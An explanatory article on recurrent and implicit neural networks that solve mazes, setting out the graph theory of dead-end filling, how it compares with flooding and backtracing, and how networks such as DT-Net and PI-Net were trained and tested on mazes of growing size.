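# Dead-end filling and other algorithms learned by recurrent maze-solving networks

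## Mazes, and networks that apply one layer many times

A maze-solving neural network takes in a picture of a maze and outputs a picture of the route from start to goal. One such network, trained only on small mazes, appears to find the route by erasing corridors that lead nowhere until only the route remains. The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this behaviour, based on work done in February 2023 at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a network of the same design has approximately learned this method, usually called dead-end filling. The method is exact only on mazes without loops.

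### The maze as a graph

A maze is a square grid of rooms with some of the walls between neighbouring rooms removed. It forms a graph whose nodes are the rooms and whose edges are the openings between them. A route is a sequence of rooms, each open to the next, that never enters the same room twice. A loop is a closed circuit of connected rooms. A dead end is a room, other than the start or goal, with at most one open neighbour.

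A maze is perfect if it has no loops and a route joins every two rooms. Graph theorists call such a maze a tree, and it has exactly one route between any two rooms. If there were two routes, A and B, they would separate at some room. After that room, A would have to reach another room on B, since both routes end in the same place. The stretches of A and B between the room where they separate and the first room where A rejoins B share only their end rooms, so together they would form a loop, which a perfect maze cannot have.

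A perfect maze is a tree, so one with 25 rooms has 24 openings and only one route between any two rooms. Opening any further wall creates a loop, because a route already joins the rooms on either side, and some pairs of rooms then have more than one route. Knutson and colleagues make their mazes with loops this way, by opening each remaining wall of a perfect maze with a probability p that they call percolation.

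The generator that made the networks' original training mazes cannot produce loops. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The generator starts in an arbitrary room, picks a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between them and moves there. When it runs out of unvisited neighbours, it backs up to the last room that still has one. Each removal connects one new room to the maze, so it never joins two rooms that already have a route between them.

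Schwarzschild and colleagues then computed the solutions with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A maze that is a tree has only one route between the start and the end, so the solutions don't show that they were chosen for being shortest. As *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out, the network's task on such mazes is to find any path.

### The maze as a picture

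The network's input is an RGB image of the maze, with three channels. Corridors are white, walls are black, the start is a green square and the goal is a red one. The target output has the same height and width but a single channel, with ones on the route and zeros elsewhere, so the route appears as a white line on black.

In these images, an opening is the same size as a room. A maze with k rooms along each side has k − 1 possible openings between them, so each side is n = 2k − 1 squares long. A maze described as "9×9" in the literature is therefore a 5×5 lattice of rooms. Of its 81 squares, 25 are rooms, 40 lie between adjacent rooms and can be either walls or openings, and 16 are corner posts, which are always black. A perfect maze of this size has 25 rooms and 24 openings, so 49 squares are white.

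We call each of these squares a cell, open if it is white and wall if it is black, and count two open cells as neighbours if they share a side. An opening has exactly two open neighbours, the rooms it joins, because posts or the outer wall flank it on the other two sides. The new graph is therefore the old one with a node added in the middle of each edge, so if the old graph was a tree, the new one is too.

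But a cell is more than one pixel. The 33×33 maze in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* is 72×72 pixels, and *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 201×201 maze has 166,464 pixels, or 408×408. Both sizes fit a layout of two pixels per cell with a border three pixels wide, although neither work states this. The last column below assumes that layout.

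| Maze size in cells | Lattice of rooms | Open cells if perfect | Image side in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 5×5 | 49 | 24 |
| 13×13 | 7×7 | 97 | 32 |
| 33×33 | 17×17 | 577 | 72 |
| 59×59 | 30×30 | 1,799 | 124 |
| 201×201 | 101×101 | 20,401 | 408 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a maze as solved only if every pixel of the output is correct. That rule suits perfect mazes, but a maze with loops may have more than one shortest path, so Knutson and colleagues accept any valid shortest path.

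### One local rule, many times over

A convolutional network processes an image with local rules. Each rule is a small table of weights, typically 3×3, which the network applies at every pixel. It multiplies the values at the pixel and its eight neighbours by the nine weights, adds the products and a constant b, and writes the sum to the same position in a new array:

y(i, j) = b + Σ w(a, c) · x(i + a, j + c), with a and c each running over −1, 0 and 1.

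The image has three channels and the arrays inside the network have many more, so the sum also runs over channels. After most layers, an operation called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the network apply thresholds. For example, on an image with one pixel per cell, a table with ones for the four side neighbours and zeros elsewhere counts a cell's open neighbours. A threshold on that count, combined with the cell's own colour, identifies dead ends.

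The weights do not depend on position or image size, so the same network can run unchanged on a 24×24 image or a 408×408 one, though its answers may be wrong. A single 3×3 table of weights reaches only one pixel in each direction, but whether a corridor belongs to the route may depend on a wall at the other end of the maze. The input pixels that can affect a given output pixel make up its receptive field, and a network with a fixed number of layers has a receptive field of fixed size.

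A recurrent network gets round this by applying the same block of layers, with the same weights, as many times as the problem needs. Write d for the maze image, T for the repeated block and P for the readout, the final layers that turn the network's internal numbers into an answer. Then

u_j = T(u_{j−1}, d) for j = 1, …, K, and the output is P(u_K).

The array u_j is the latent state after j iterations, and K is the total number of iterations. A user can increase K after training because the extra iterations need no new weights.

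The recurrent maze solver of Bansal and colleagues, which Knutson and colleagues call DT-Net, has become the standard example. Its latent state has the height and width of the image, with 128 numbers at each pixel. One convolutional layer turns the image into the initial state u_0. Each iteration applies five convolutional layers, one that merges the state with the image and four that process the result. The readout uses three more layers to give each pixel two scores, one for "on the route" and one for "off it", and the higher score decides the pixel's colour. At 2,000 iterations the network is 10,004 layers deep, but it has only about 0.78 million weights.

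If all five layers in an iteration use 3×3 tables, information travels at most five pixels, or two and a half cells, per iteration. Crossing a 9×9 maze in a straight line takes about four iterations, and crossing a 201×201 maze about eighty. A signal that has to follow the corridors needs more iterations. A larger maze therefore needs a larger K, and by raising K, Bansal and colleagues extended networks trained on 9×9 mazes to 201×201 mazes.

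In earlier designs, the maze entered the network only once, through u_0. The d in T(u_{j−1}, d) means that the block also receives the original image at every iteration, which is called recall, or input injection. Bansal and colleagues introduced recall because a state that passes through the same imperfect block thousands of times may lose or distort information about the maze. To test it, they ran networks on a 13×13 maze for 50 iterations, replaced the latent state with the state from a different maze, and continued the run. Networks with recall recovered the route through the original maze in at least 97% of cases, and networks without recall never did.

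Recall matters to any explanation that says the network erases corridors, because it supplies the unchanged input image at every iteration. If a corridor disappears from the output, only the latent state can hold the record of its removal, and every later iteration has to preserve that record even though the corridor is still white in the input.

An implicit network has no K in its definition. Its output is P(u*), where u* is a state that satisfies

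u* = T(u*, d).

Such a state is a fixed point, meaning that applying T again leaves it unchanged. Knutson and colleagues note that an implicit network can be viewed as a recurrent network with recall and infinitely many iterations. Their example is PI-Net, a maze solver from a 2022 paper by Anil and colleagues. PI-Net searches for u* with Broyden's method, a general routine for solving equations, whose intermediate guesses may differ from the states produced by applying T repeatedly.

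DT-Net may also settle at a fixed point, but its definition does not require one. P maps many different latent states to the same image, so the state can keep changing after the answer has stopped changing.

### Which procedure did the network learn?

Neither these equations nor the training specifies what the weights do with a maze. During training, the network is scored on its finished answers and, as Bansal and colleagues stress, gets no supervision on what any single step should accomplish.

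Many procedures find the same route through a perfect maze. Breadth-first search spreads outward from the start one cell at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall until reaching the goal, then crosses out every stretch covered in both directions, is left with the same cells. Dead-end filling leaves them too. A perfect score on perfect mazes of any size is therefore equally good evidence for all three. Success on a 201×201 maze after training on 9×9 mazes is evidence against the network having memorised its training set, but it doesn't help determine which of the scalable procedures the network uses.

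Mazes with loops can distinguish breadth-first search from dead-end filling. If the start and goal lie on a ring of corridor, with routes of four and ten cells between them, breadth-first search returns the shorter route. Dead-end filling keeps both routes because the ring has no dead ends.

Knutson and colleagues use "emulate" to mean that a network gives the same final output as an algorithm, even when that output is wrong. Matching wrong outputs are more informative than matching correct ones, because any two solvers agree on the mazes they both solve correctly, while unrelated procedures are unlikely to make the same mistake down to the pixel. By this measure, DT-Net agrees with dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes.

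Matching an algorithm's steps is a stronger requirement. The readout P works on any latent state, not just the last, so a run of the network yields a series of images P(u_1), P(u_2), and so on, which one can compare with the algorithm's series of half-filled mazes. The two series may advance at different rates. An iteration that reaches two and a half cells might fill two cells of a corridor where the textbook version fills one, so a fair comparison checks whether each image matches some stage of the filling and whether the stages come in the right order. The evidence in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* is of this type, and consists of plots of the output over 40 iterations from a copy of the network trained for the paper.

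The difference matters because a network could pass the test on outputs without filling anything. Dead-end filling leaves exactly the cells that lie on a loop or on a route linking the loops, the start and the goal to one another. A procedure that located those cells directly would give the same output on every maze, including the same errors, and only its intermediate images would differ. Even those images show only what P extracts from the latent state, not how the 128 numbers at each pixel produce it.

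## How dead-end filling works and what it leaves in a maze with loops

Dead-end filling repeatedly turns every dead end into wall. A person solving a maze on paper does this by shading each blind corridor from its closed end back to the nearest junction. Shading one corridor may turn the junction itself into a dead end, so the solver checks the maze again and continues until no dead ends are left. The cells still open at that point are the residue, which in a perfect maze is the route.

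Dead-end filling requires knowing the layout of the whole maze, so someone walking through an unfamiliar maze can't use it. A network that receives the maze as a picture has the full layout from the start.

### The rule

A convolutional network updates all positions at once, so the natural version to compare with it treats all cells in parallel:

```
Input:  the open cells, the start s and the goal t

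repeat
    for every open cell x other than s and t, at the same time:
        n(x) = number of open cells that share a side with x
    turn every such x with n(x) ≤ 1 into wall
until a round changes nothing

Output: the cells that are still open
```

In symbols, let a_r(x) be 1 if cell x is open after r rounds and 0 if it is wall. Then a_{r+1}(x) = 1 exactly when a_r(x) = 1 and one of two conditions holds: x is the start or goal, or

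Σ a_r(y) ≥ 2, with y running over the four cells that share a side with x.

A convolutional network can carry out such a round in a layer or two.

The start and goal are exempt because they often sit at the end of a corridor. Without the exemption, filling would close every cell in a perfect maze. The rule also closes cells with no open neighbours. These occur only in pockets with no connection to the start or goal, because closing the tip of a corridor never separates the remaining cells.

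The paper version and the parallel version close cells in different orders but leave the same residue. A set of open cells is stable if it contains the start and goal and each of its other cells has at least two neighbours in the set. Filling can never close a cell of a stable set, whatever the order, because the first such cell to close would still have at least two open neighbours and so would not be a dead end. When filling stops, the open cells form a stable set, since otherwise there would be another dead end to close. The residue is therefore the largest stable set in the maze. The argument also covers a solver that fills two or three cells of a corridor in one step, as DT-Net's receptive field would allow.

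### Why only the route survives in a perfect maze

The proof has to show that every cell on the route stays open and that every other cell closes.

Every cell on a route, except the two ends, has the route's previous and next cells as neighbours, so the route is a stable set and filling cannot break it. This half of the proof does not require the maze to be perfect. In any maze, filling leaves every route from start to goal intact, though it may leave extra cells open.

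For the other half, suppose that filling has stopped and some cells off the route are still open. Let x be one of these cells that is farthest from the route. In a perfect maze, exactly one neighbour of x is nearer to the route, and the others are one step farther away. A second nearer neighbour, or one at the same distance, would give x a second way to the route and so complete a loop. The farther neighbours are already closed, because no open cell is farther from the route than x, so x has at most one open neighbour. Since the start and goal are on the route, x is neither of them, so x is a dead end and filling can't have stopped.

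The same reasoning gives the number of rounds. The cells off the route form side branches, and each branch closes from its tips inward, with each cell closing one round after the last of the cells beyond it. However long the route is, filling takes one round for each cell between the route and the farthest tip of the deepest side branch, counting the tip, plus a final round in which nothing changes.

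How deep the branches go depends on how the maze was generated. Aldous-Broder and Wilson's algorithms, which sample all perfect mazes evenly, turn around 30% of cells into dead ends, according to *Mazes for Programmers*. The first round of filling closes about that many cells. The recursive backtracker, the depth-first procedure used to generate the networks' training mazes, produces significantly fewer dead ends, and they tend to be longer, so filling closes fewer cells in each round and needs more rounds.

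### A worked example

Take a 3×3 lattice of rooms with eight openings, with the start at A and the goal at I:

```
A───B───C
    │   │
D───E   F
│   │
G   H───I
```

This is a perfect maze, with nine rooms and eight openings. The table shows how many open neighbours each room has at the start of each round.

| Round | A (start) | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
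| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | wall | wall | 2 | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |

F and G close in the first round. C and D each lose an open neighbour as a result, so they close in the second. In the third round, only A and I have fewer than two open neighbours, and both are exempt. This leaves A-B-E-H-I, which is the route.

In the picture a network receives, each opening is its own cell, so the same maze has 17 open cells and filling takes four rounds instead of two. F closes first, then the opening between F and C, then C, then the opening between C and B. The branch at D and G shrinks at the same pace. Five rooms and the four openings between them remain, nine cells in all.

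Now remove the wall between G and H:

```
A───B───C
    │   │
D───E   F
│   │
G───H───I
```

G now has two open neighbours, D and H, so only F closes in the first round, and only C in the second. In the third round, B, D and G have two open neighbours each, and E and H have three, so filling stops. The remaining cells include both the shortest route, A-B-E-H-I, and the detour E-D-G-H, so an answer drawn from them would show the whole loop without indicating which side to take.

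Opening any of the other three walls instead also leaves a loop unfilled. Removing the wall between E and F leaves the ring B-C-F-E. Removing the wall between A and D gives two equally short routes from A to E, and both remain. Removing the wall between F and I also leaves two equally short routes, which separate at B and meet again only at the goal.

Filling never removes a loop. Closing a dead end removes one room and one opening, so the number of openings minus the number of rooms stays the same. In a connected maze, that difference plus one is the number of independent loops. The second maze has nine rooms and nine openings, and its residue has seven of each, so both have one loop.

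### The residue as a 2-core

The 2-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than two neighbours. Dead-end filling does the same to the maze graph G, except that it never removes the start s or the goal t. Adding an imaginary edge between s and t eliminates this difference.

Call the enlarged graph G + st. Any route from s to t, together with the new edge, makes a closed circuit, and every cell on a circuit has at least two neighbours. Ordinary pruning of G + st, with no exemptions, therefore never removes the start or the goal. For every other cell, the new edge leaves the neighbour count as it was. Pruning G + st and filling the maze must then remove the same cells in the same rounds, so

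residue = 2-core of (G + st).

The argument assumes that a route exists and that the start and goal aren't neighbours. In the picture, they never share a side, because at least one cell separates any two rooms. By default, the software that Knutson and colleagues use to make their mazes also prevents the start and goal from being adjacent rooms.

This gives a second proof that filling works in a perfect maze. G has no loops, so the only circuit in G + st is the route plus the imaginary edge, and pruning removes everything outside that circuit.

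In a maze with loops, the 2-core consists of every cell on a circuit and every cell on a corridor that connects two circuits. These cells all survive filling because each has at least two neighbours among them. No other cell can survive. If x is in the 2-core but not on any circuit, a walk can leave x through one of its neighbours and continue without ever turning back, since every remaining cell has at least two neighbours. The maze is finite, so the walk must eventually return to a cell it has already visited, completing a circuit. A second walk, leaving x through a different neighbour, also ends in a circuit. The two circuits lie on opposite sides of x, because otherwise x would be on a circuit itself, so x is part of a corridor between them.

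The residue consists of all the routes from start to goal, all the loops in the maze, and all the corridors that connect these with one another. Filling can therefore leave more than the route even when a maze has only one. If the goal in the second example moves from I to C, the only route is A-B-C, and the passage between B and E connects it to the ring E-D-G-H. Filling closes F and I in the first round and then stops with seven rooms open, three on the route and four in the ring.

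Dead-end filling therefore solves a connected maze exactly when the maze has no loops. If there is a loop, all of its cells stay in the residue, and no route can pass through all of them without revisiting one. Knutson and colleagues found that the trained network also leaves loops in its output.

This makes it possible to calculate how often the algorithm should succeed when walls open at random. A k×k lattice has 2k(k − 1) places for an opening, and a perfect maze uses k² − 1 of them, which leaves (k − 1)² walls. If each of these opens with probability p, the maze remains free of loops with probability

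(1 − p)^((k − 1)²).

For p = 0.01, the success rate is about 85% for a 9×9 maze, which has 16 such walls, about 8% for a 33×33 maze, which has 256, and 0.02% for a 59×59 maze, which has 841. For p = 0.1, the rate for a 9×9 maze is only 19%. A network that emulated the algorithm exactly would have the same success rates, and running it for longer would not raise them.

### How much help the residue is

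The passages left after filling may still be useful when they include loops, since they contain every route. Fahmi and Suroso (2022), in *A Simulation-Based Study of Maze-Solving-Robot Navigation for Educational Purposes*, measured how much they help a simulated robot. They compared five methods on six mazes of 81×61 cells, running each method a hundred times per maze. The robot that used dead-end filling received a map of the maze and marked every passage that led to a dead end before it set off. At intersections with more than one unmarked passage, it chose between them at random.

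The table compares its average number of steps with those of two other robots. One turned at random at every intersection. The other used Trémaux's method, in which the robot marks the passages it has walked and never takes a passage more than twice.

| Maze | Finish | Random turns | Trémaux | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends only | corner | 1,871 | 733 | 153 |
| Dead ends and loops | corner | 1,727 | 626 | 919 |
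| Loops only | corner | 1,285 | 712 | 1,388 |
| Dead ends only | centre | 2,759 | 774 | 130 |
| Dead ends and loops | centre | 2,036 | 712 | 960 |
| Loops only | centre | 1,626 | 710 | 1,461 |

In the mazes with only dead ends, filling left only one path, and the robot followed it directly to the finish. The other four methods each averaged at least 700 steps. The mazes with only loops had no dead ends to fill, and the robot did about as badly as the one that turned at random. The type of maze hardly affected how well Trémaux's method did.

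Six mazes are a small sample, and the comparison favors dead-end filling, because its robot had a map while the others had to explore, and the filling itself took no steps. But the pattern is consistent with the theory. The robot with the map also reached the finish in every run, as expected if filling never cuts a route.

Loops cause a different failure in wall following, where the robot keeps following the same wall. When the finish was in the centre of a maze with loops, Fahmi and Suroso's wall-following robots never reached it, because the wall they followed did not connect to it. Knutson and colleagues cite Hendrawan's 2020 comparison of wall following and dead-end filling for the dead-end filling algorithm, but that comparison covers only perfect mazes, where both methods always work.

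### Flooding and backtracing

Breadth-first search, which does cope with loops, has a grid version known as Lee's algorithm, after C. Y. Lee, who published it in 1961. Wire routing on computer chips is one of its uses. It has two phases:

1. Flooding. Label the start 0. In round i, label every unlabelled open neighbour of a cell with label i − 1 with the number i. Stop when the goal has a label.
2. Backtracing. Begin at the goal and move to a neighbour whose label is lower by one. Repeat until reaching the start. The cells visited form a shortest route.

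In the example with the wall between G and H open and the goal at I, flooding gives A the label 0, B the label 1, and C and E the label 2. D, F and H receive 3, and G and I receive 4. Backtracing then goes from I to H, E, B and A. It does not take the detour through D and G, because both have higher labels than E.

Dead-end filling cannot make this choice, because every cell in a plain ring has the same number of neighbours. Distance from the start does vary, increasing along both sides of the ring from the point where the route enters.

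Dead-end filling can be faster or slower than flooding and backtracing, depending on the maze. Flooding takes as many rounds as the shortest route has steps, and backtracing takes the same number again. Filling takes as many rounds as the deepest side branch has cells. In an unbranched corridor of N cells with the start and goal at opposite ends, there is nothing to fill, while flooding and backtracing together take 2(N − 1) rounds. If the start is at one end and the goal is two cells away, flooding and backtracing take four rounds, while filling takes N − 3 because it fills the cells beyond the goal one at a time from the far end.

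| | Dead-end filling | Flooding and backtracing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds on a perfect maze | Depth of the deepest side branch | Twice the length of the route |
| Information stored per cell | Open or closed (1 bit) | Distance from the start (6 bits for a 9×9 perfect maze, 15 for 201×201) |
| Result in a maze with loops | All routes, all loops and the corridors between them | One shortest route |

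Loops usually make filling stop sooner because they leave fewer dead ends to fill. Filling changes nothing in a braid maze, which has no dead ends.

Filling stores only one bit per cell at every maze size, whereas a distance can be as large as 48 in a 9×9 perfect maze and 20,400 in a 201×201 one. A network that represented distance by the size of a number would therefore need values on the larger maze far outside the range it had used in training. This may be one reason a network trained on small mazes would learn something like filling, but it isn't decisive, because flooding can work without distances. Each cell could store only which neighbour the flood came from, which takes three bits at any maze size and is enough for backtracing. DT-Net's latent state has ample room for either.

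Dead-end filling keeps only one bit per cell, and its drawback is that a closed cell never reopens. If the record of closed cells were replaced halfway through with the record from a different maze, the rule would continue from the wrong cells and could not restore the route. The networks with recall built by Bansal and colleagues almost always recovered from such a replacement. So if a network of this kind fills dead ends, it must also be able to reopen a corridor it has wrongly closed, which the textbook rule cannot do.

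### Variants that break loops

Some extensions of dead-end filling turn loops into dead ends and then fill them. The maze programmer Walter Pullen devised several, including a cul-de-sac filler that removes nooses, which are blind corridors with a single loop at the end. It finds the junction where the loop begins and ends, and builds a wall there across one side of the loop. This turns the loop into one long dead end, which ordinary filling removes. In the example with the goal at C, the ring E-D-G-H is a noose once I has closed. A wall between E and D makes D a dead end. D, G, H and E then close in turn, which leaves A-B-C.

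This removes loops that no route enters, if they are simple enough. A blind alley filler, also Pullen's, removes any section of the maze that connects to the rest by a single passage, however many loops the section contains. It finds these sections by sending a wall follower down each passage from each junction and checking whether the follower comes back the same way. This is slow and takes far more computation than counting open neighbours. Neither variant can choose between two routes around a ring on the way to the goal, because both sides lead there.

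Pullen's collision solver makes that choice by combining filling with flooding. It floods the maze from the start and builds a wall wherever two fronts of the flood meet in a corridor. Then it fills the dead ends this creates and repeats the procedure until no fronts collide. This leaves the set of all shortest routes. In the example with the goal at I, the flood passes E and splits, and the two fronts reach G from D and H in the same round. A wall at G makes D a dead end, and filling leaves the route A-B-E-H-I.

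## How the maze solvers were trained

DT-Net's designers trained it on small mazes paired with the correct routes and scored its answers pixel by pixel. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusted the weights to improve the score. No one programmed dead-end filling into the network, so if it fills dead ends, the cause must be the mazes, the architecture or the scoring.

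### The training mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained the first of these recurrent maze solvers on 50,000 perfect mazes of 9×9 cells and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. DT-Net and PI-Net were later trained on the same kind of 9×9 mazes. Each 9×9 maze is built on a 5×5 lattice, which allows 557,568,000 different perfect mazes, so the training set contains at most one in 11,000 of them.

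The mazes share several features that the task does not require. They have no loops, come from a single generator, and are all the same size, so no route is longer than 49 cells. According to Knutson and colleagues, the start also always has exactly one open neighbour.

The last point conflicts with the published description of the data. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) write in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* that the generator picks both endpoints at random, which would put many starts in the middle of a corridor or at a junction. The networks' behaviour supports the account by Knutson and colleagues. DT-Net solved all their 9×9 mazes when the start was at a dead end, but only 72% when the start could be anywhere. A network trained on many corridor and junction starts would be unlikely to fail on so many of them.

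### Overthinking

The 2021 networks had no recall, and their repeated block had four layers. During training, the block ran a fixed number of times, and only the last output counted toward the loss.

Repeating one block helped a little even without extra iterations. At a depth of 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 30% of the 13×13 mazes, compared with 23% for networks with separate weights in every layer. Extra iterations helped much more. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes in 20 iterations and more than 70% in 25.

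But the gains did not last. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a network trained with six iterations had the correct route at iteration 7, kept it at iteration 8, and got a few pixels wrong at iteration 9. The researchers worked around this by taking the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence. They also noted that a person given extra time does not suddenly get a solved maze wrong.

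Bansal and colleagues call this problem overthinking. Their networks without recall did best on 13×13 mazes at about iteration 40, and accuracy collapsed with further iterations. The latent state changed more with each iteration instead of less. To fix this, they added recall and a new way of scoring.

### DT-Net's layers and their reach

DT-Net keeps the four-layer block of the earlier networks and adds the merging layer that recall requires. A skip connection adds the input of each pair of the four layers to that pair's output, so the pair only has to compute a correction to the state.

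To reach five pixels per iteration, the network must use 3×3 tables in the merging layer too. Bansal and colleagues do not give the size of that layer's tables, but it can be worked out from the number of weights. A layer of 3×3 tables has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels. The count below leaves out constants, which the 2021 networks did not have.

| Part | Channels | Weights |
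|---|---|---|
| Image to initial state | 3 to 128 | 3,456 |
| Merging state and image | 131 to 128 | 150,912 |
| Four processing layers | 128 to 128 each | 589,824 |
| Readout | 128 to 32 to 8 to 2 | 39,312 |
| Total | | 783,504 |

All five layers use 3×3 tables, which matches the 0.78 million weights that Knutson and colleagues report. If the merging layer used 1×1 tables, the total would be 0.65 million. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirm that the mazes are laid out with two pixels per cell, so the network's reach grows by two and a half cells per iteration. With the first layer and the readout included, an output pixel after K iterations can depend on input up to 5K + 4 pixels away.

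DT-Net ran for at most 30 iterations during training. At full speed, a signal needs only about 20 iterations to follow even the longest possible route in a 9×9 maze, which is 48 steps.

### The progressive loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For each pixel i, DT-Net's two output scores give a probability p_i for the correct label, and the loss for an answer is the average over all N pixels,

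ℓ = −(1/N) Σ log p_i.

The earlier networks were scored in this way only after the last iteration. Such a network can learn to do one thing at iteration 5 and another at iteration 25, as long as the answer is right at the end, and nothing prepares it for iteration 31. Bansal and colleagues added a second term, the progressive loss. With m = 30 as the maximum number of iterations, each training step on a batch of mazes goes as follows:

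1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and a random number k between 1 and m − n.
2. Run the block n times without tracking gradients, the quantities that tell training how each weight affected the result. Keep the state u_n.
3. Continue from u_n for k more iterations, this time tracking gradients. Score the answer, which gives ℓ_prog.
4. Start again from the initial state, run all m iterations with gradients, and score that answer, which gives ℓ_max.
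5. Adjust the weights to reduce L = (1 − α) ℓ_max + α ℓ_prog.

Step 2 tracks no gradients, so u_n is a constant in the second term. This term rewards weights that make the last k iterations useful from whatever state the first n produced. Because n changes from batch to batch, counting iterations helps the network little, and a block that always moves the current state closer to the answer does well.

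The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, from only the full run at α = 0 to only the progressive term at α = 1. For mazes, Bansal and colleagues tried 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and found that 0.01 worked best. The table shows the average peak accuracy of their networks after training on 9×9 mazes, with the variation between training runs. The averages leave out networks that solved less than 99% of their training mazes. One in five networks with recall fell below that threshold.

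| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in every block | 38.2% ± 5.3 | 0% |
| Repeated block, no recall, α = 0 | 85.6% ± 2.8 | 0% |
| Repeated block, no recall, α = 0.01 | 86.1% ± 4.0 | 0% |
| Recall, α = 0 | 99.9% ± 0.0 | 82.7% ± 15.1 |
| Recall, α = 0.01 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 97.3% ± 0.7 |

Recall mattered more than the progressive loss. Without recall, no network solved a single 59×59 maze, with or without the progressive loss. Some networks with recall did well without the progressive loss but others did not, so the loss mainly made training more reliable.

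But recall is not enough if a network is trained with too few iterations. Anil, Pokle and colleagues trained one network with recall for only eight iterations in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). On 13×13 mazes, it did best at iteration 12, when it solved 87%, and got worse with more iterations. A similar network trained with 32 iterations solved all of the mazes and could run for 500 iterations without losing accuracy. At DT-Net's speed, a signal travels 20 cells in eight iterations, which is less than the length of many routes in a 9×9 maze. The first network may have had to learn shortcuts that work only on short routes.

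### How PI-Net was trained

Anil and colleagues studied overthinking using a property they call path independence. A network is path independent if, for a given input, its long-run behaviour is the same whatever state it starts in. For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 is path independent, because x approaches 1 from any starting value and extra steps can only bring it closer. Repeatedly replacing x with x + 1 is not path independent, because the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

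Path independence requires recall, which supplies the maze image to the network at every iteration. Without recall, the maze could affect the final state only through the initial state. Since a path-independent network's final state doesn't depend on its initial state, the network would give every maze the same answer.

According to Knutson and colleagues, PI-Net's training encouraged path independence in two ways. Half of the mazes in each batch started from a state of zeros, because the network starts from zeros in use, and the other half started from random noise. The number of solver steps also varied. The correct answer to a maze stayed the same regardless of the initial state or the number of steps, so weights that let the initial state influence the answer scored badly.

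Anil and colleagues describe both techniques for networks that compute prefix sums, a simpler task in which the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Their account of the maze networks is different. These trained for 150 passes through the data with 32 ordinary iterations, and then for another 100 passes with implicit gradients. This second method finds the fixed point u* and asks how it would move if a weight w changed slightly:

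du*/dw = (I − ∂T/∂u)⁻¹ ∂T/∂w,

where I is the identity matrix and both derivatives are taken at u*. Only the fixed point appears in the formula. The states that the solver passed through on the way have no effect on the update, so this phase of training gives no reward for a good early answer.

### Results on larger mazes

Bansal and colleagues make the boldest claims about maze size. On a test set of 100 mazes of 201×201 cells, their network solved 74 with 2,000 iterations. Another 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Most of these failures look like small errors, since running out of time would probably have left whole stretches of corridor wrong.

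They also show one solved maze of 801×801 cells, in an image 1,608 pixels wide. The number of iterations it took is uncertain. The caption gives 10,000 iterations and 100,004 layers, and Schwarzschild's doctoral dissertation, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), repeats both figures. But DT-Net has 5K + 4 layers after K iterations, so 10,000 iterations would make only 50,004 layers. The main text of the original paper gives 20,000 iterations, which matches the layer count in the caption.

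A University of Maryland project page describes the network as able to solve problems of "seemingly arbitrary size". The evidence for the largest mazes is thin, consisting of a hundred mazes at 201×201 and a single example at 801×801.

Knutson and colleagues retested the best published version of each network on 100 new mazes of each size from 9×9, 19×19 and so on up to 99×99. As in training, these were perfect mazes with dead-end starts. DT-Net solved every one with 3,000 iterations. Bansal and colleagues had reported 97% for 59×59 mazes, but their figure is an average over several networks that ran for about 1,000 iterations. Solving all 100 mazes of one size is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% at that size.

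PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but less accurate on mazes larger than 59×59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 solver iterations as after 3,000, so too few iterations did not cause the decline. The decline might reflect the equation solver as well as the learned weights. The solver, Broyden's method, builds an approximation from stored states, and a threshold limits how many it can use. At a threshold of 40, apparently the original setting, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the threshold to 1,000, which required much more memory.

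### Did the scoring favour dead-end filling?

The progressive loss may explain why a network would learn to fill dead ends. If the output may be scored at any iteration, the best procedure is one whose partial results are already good. In the worked example, the picture of the perfect maze has eight open cells off the route. If a network outputs the cells still open after each round of filling, the number of wrong cells falls from eight to six, four, two and zero. Flooding needs eight rounds to reach the goal, and until then its labels don't show which cells are on the route.

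Dead-end filling also applies the same local rule in every round, so a network can continue it from any intermediate state without knowing how many rounds have passed.

This argument has several problems as an explanation of DT-Net. First, early answers had very little weight in training. Given how n and k are drawn, the stopping point n + k averages 22.75 and is 25 or later half the time. Only 7% of draws stop within the first ten iterations. Since the whole progressive term has a weight of 1%, these early answers make up less than a thousandth of the total weight. They may matter more late in training, when the loss on full runs is close to zero and much of the remaining loss comes from unfinished answers. But larger values of α, which would have given early answers more weight, produced worse results on mazes.

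Networks trained without this pressure also extrapolated. Those with recall and α = 0 solved 83% of 59×59 mazes on average, although during training they were scored only on their answers at iteration 30. The 32-iteration network that Anil and colleagues trained with ordinary gradients solved 13×13 mazes perfectly.

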